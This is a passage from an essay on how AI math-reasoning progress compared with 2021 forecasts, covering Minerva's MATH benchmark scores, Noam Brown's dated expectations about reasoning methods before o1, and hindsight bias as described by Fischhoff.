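Forecasts from 2021 can be used to check later explanations without relying on anyone's memory. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the MATH benchmark, commissioned predictions of the best score any model would reach on it. The forecasters expected the top score to rise from 6.9 to 12.7 percent by the end of June 2022 and to about 50 percent by mid-2025.

On June 30, 2022, Google announced Minerva, a version of PaLM further trained on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. According to Brown's lecture, Minerva solved 33.6 percent of MATH when it gave one answer per problem, and 50.3 percent when it sampled many answers and the most common one was used. It had reached the level forecast for 2025 three years early.

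The first gain came early by the standards of 2021. Hendrycks and colleagues had called reaching 40 percent by scale alone impractical. Fifteen months later, a model passed 40 percent using a larger network, more mathematical text, written steps and voting. Even without voting, it scored more than two and a half times what the forecasters had expected.

The gains came earlier than forecasters expected, but they may still have come later than they could have. The forecasters had to extrapolate from published scores, which came from models that mostly gave answers without working. Such forecasts tend to be too low when a large and easy improvement has not yet been used, and these were. Minerva's result is a reason to think that researchers in 2021 underestimated the models they already had.

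There is no equally clear forecast of the second gain, but Brown's statements can stand in for one. In late 2021 he expected a general method of reasoning to take a long time, and two years later he had seen enough to believe in it. He had described the problem to Imbue as wide open 19 months before OpenAI released o1. The gain came earlier than he expected, though it may have come about when Sutskever expected, if Brown remembers their conversation correctly.

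These dated statements are valuable because people don't reliably remember what they expected before they knew the outcome. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate the chances of four possible outcomes. Readers who were told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. Fischhoff called the effect "creeping determinism", and psychologists now usually call it hindsight bias.

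Hindsight can distort this history in two opposite ways. Once RL on chains of thought has worked, the method looks obvious, and the years without it look like negligence. Brown warns against this when he says that the best research seems obvious only in retrospect. Hindsight can also make the actual course of events look inevitable, as though GPT-4 had to come first and o1 could not have appeared in any other year. This may partly explain the podcast hosts' claim that reasoning was possible only after GPT-4, since nobody had seen events unfold differently.

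Brown's testimony is fairly credible. Hindsight tends to make people remember expecting a success, but Brown remembers doubting that it would come soon, and the February 2023 interview matches that memory. His view of what GPT-3 or an early GPT-4 would have done with a long RL run is not a memory, so the interview can't confirm it.
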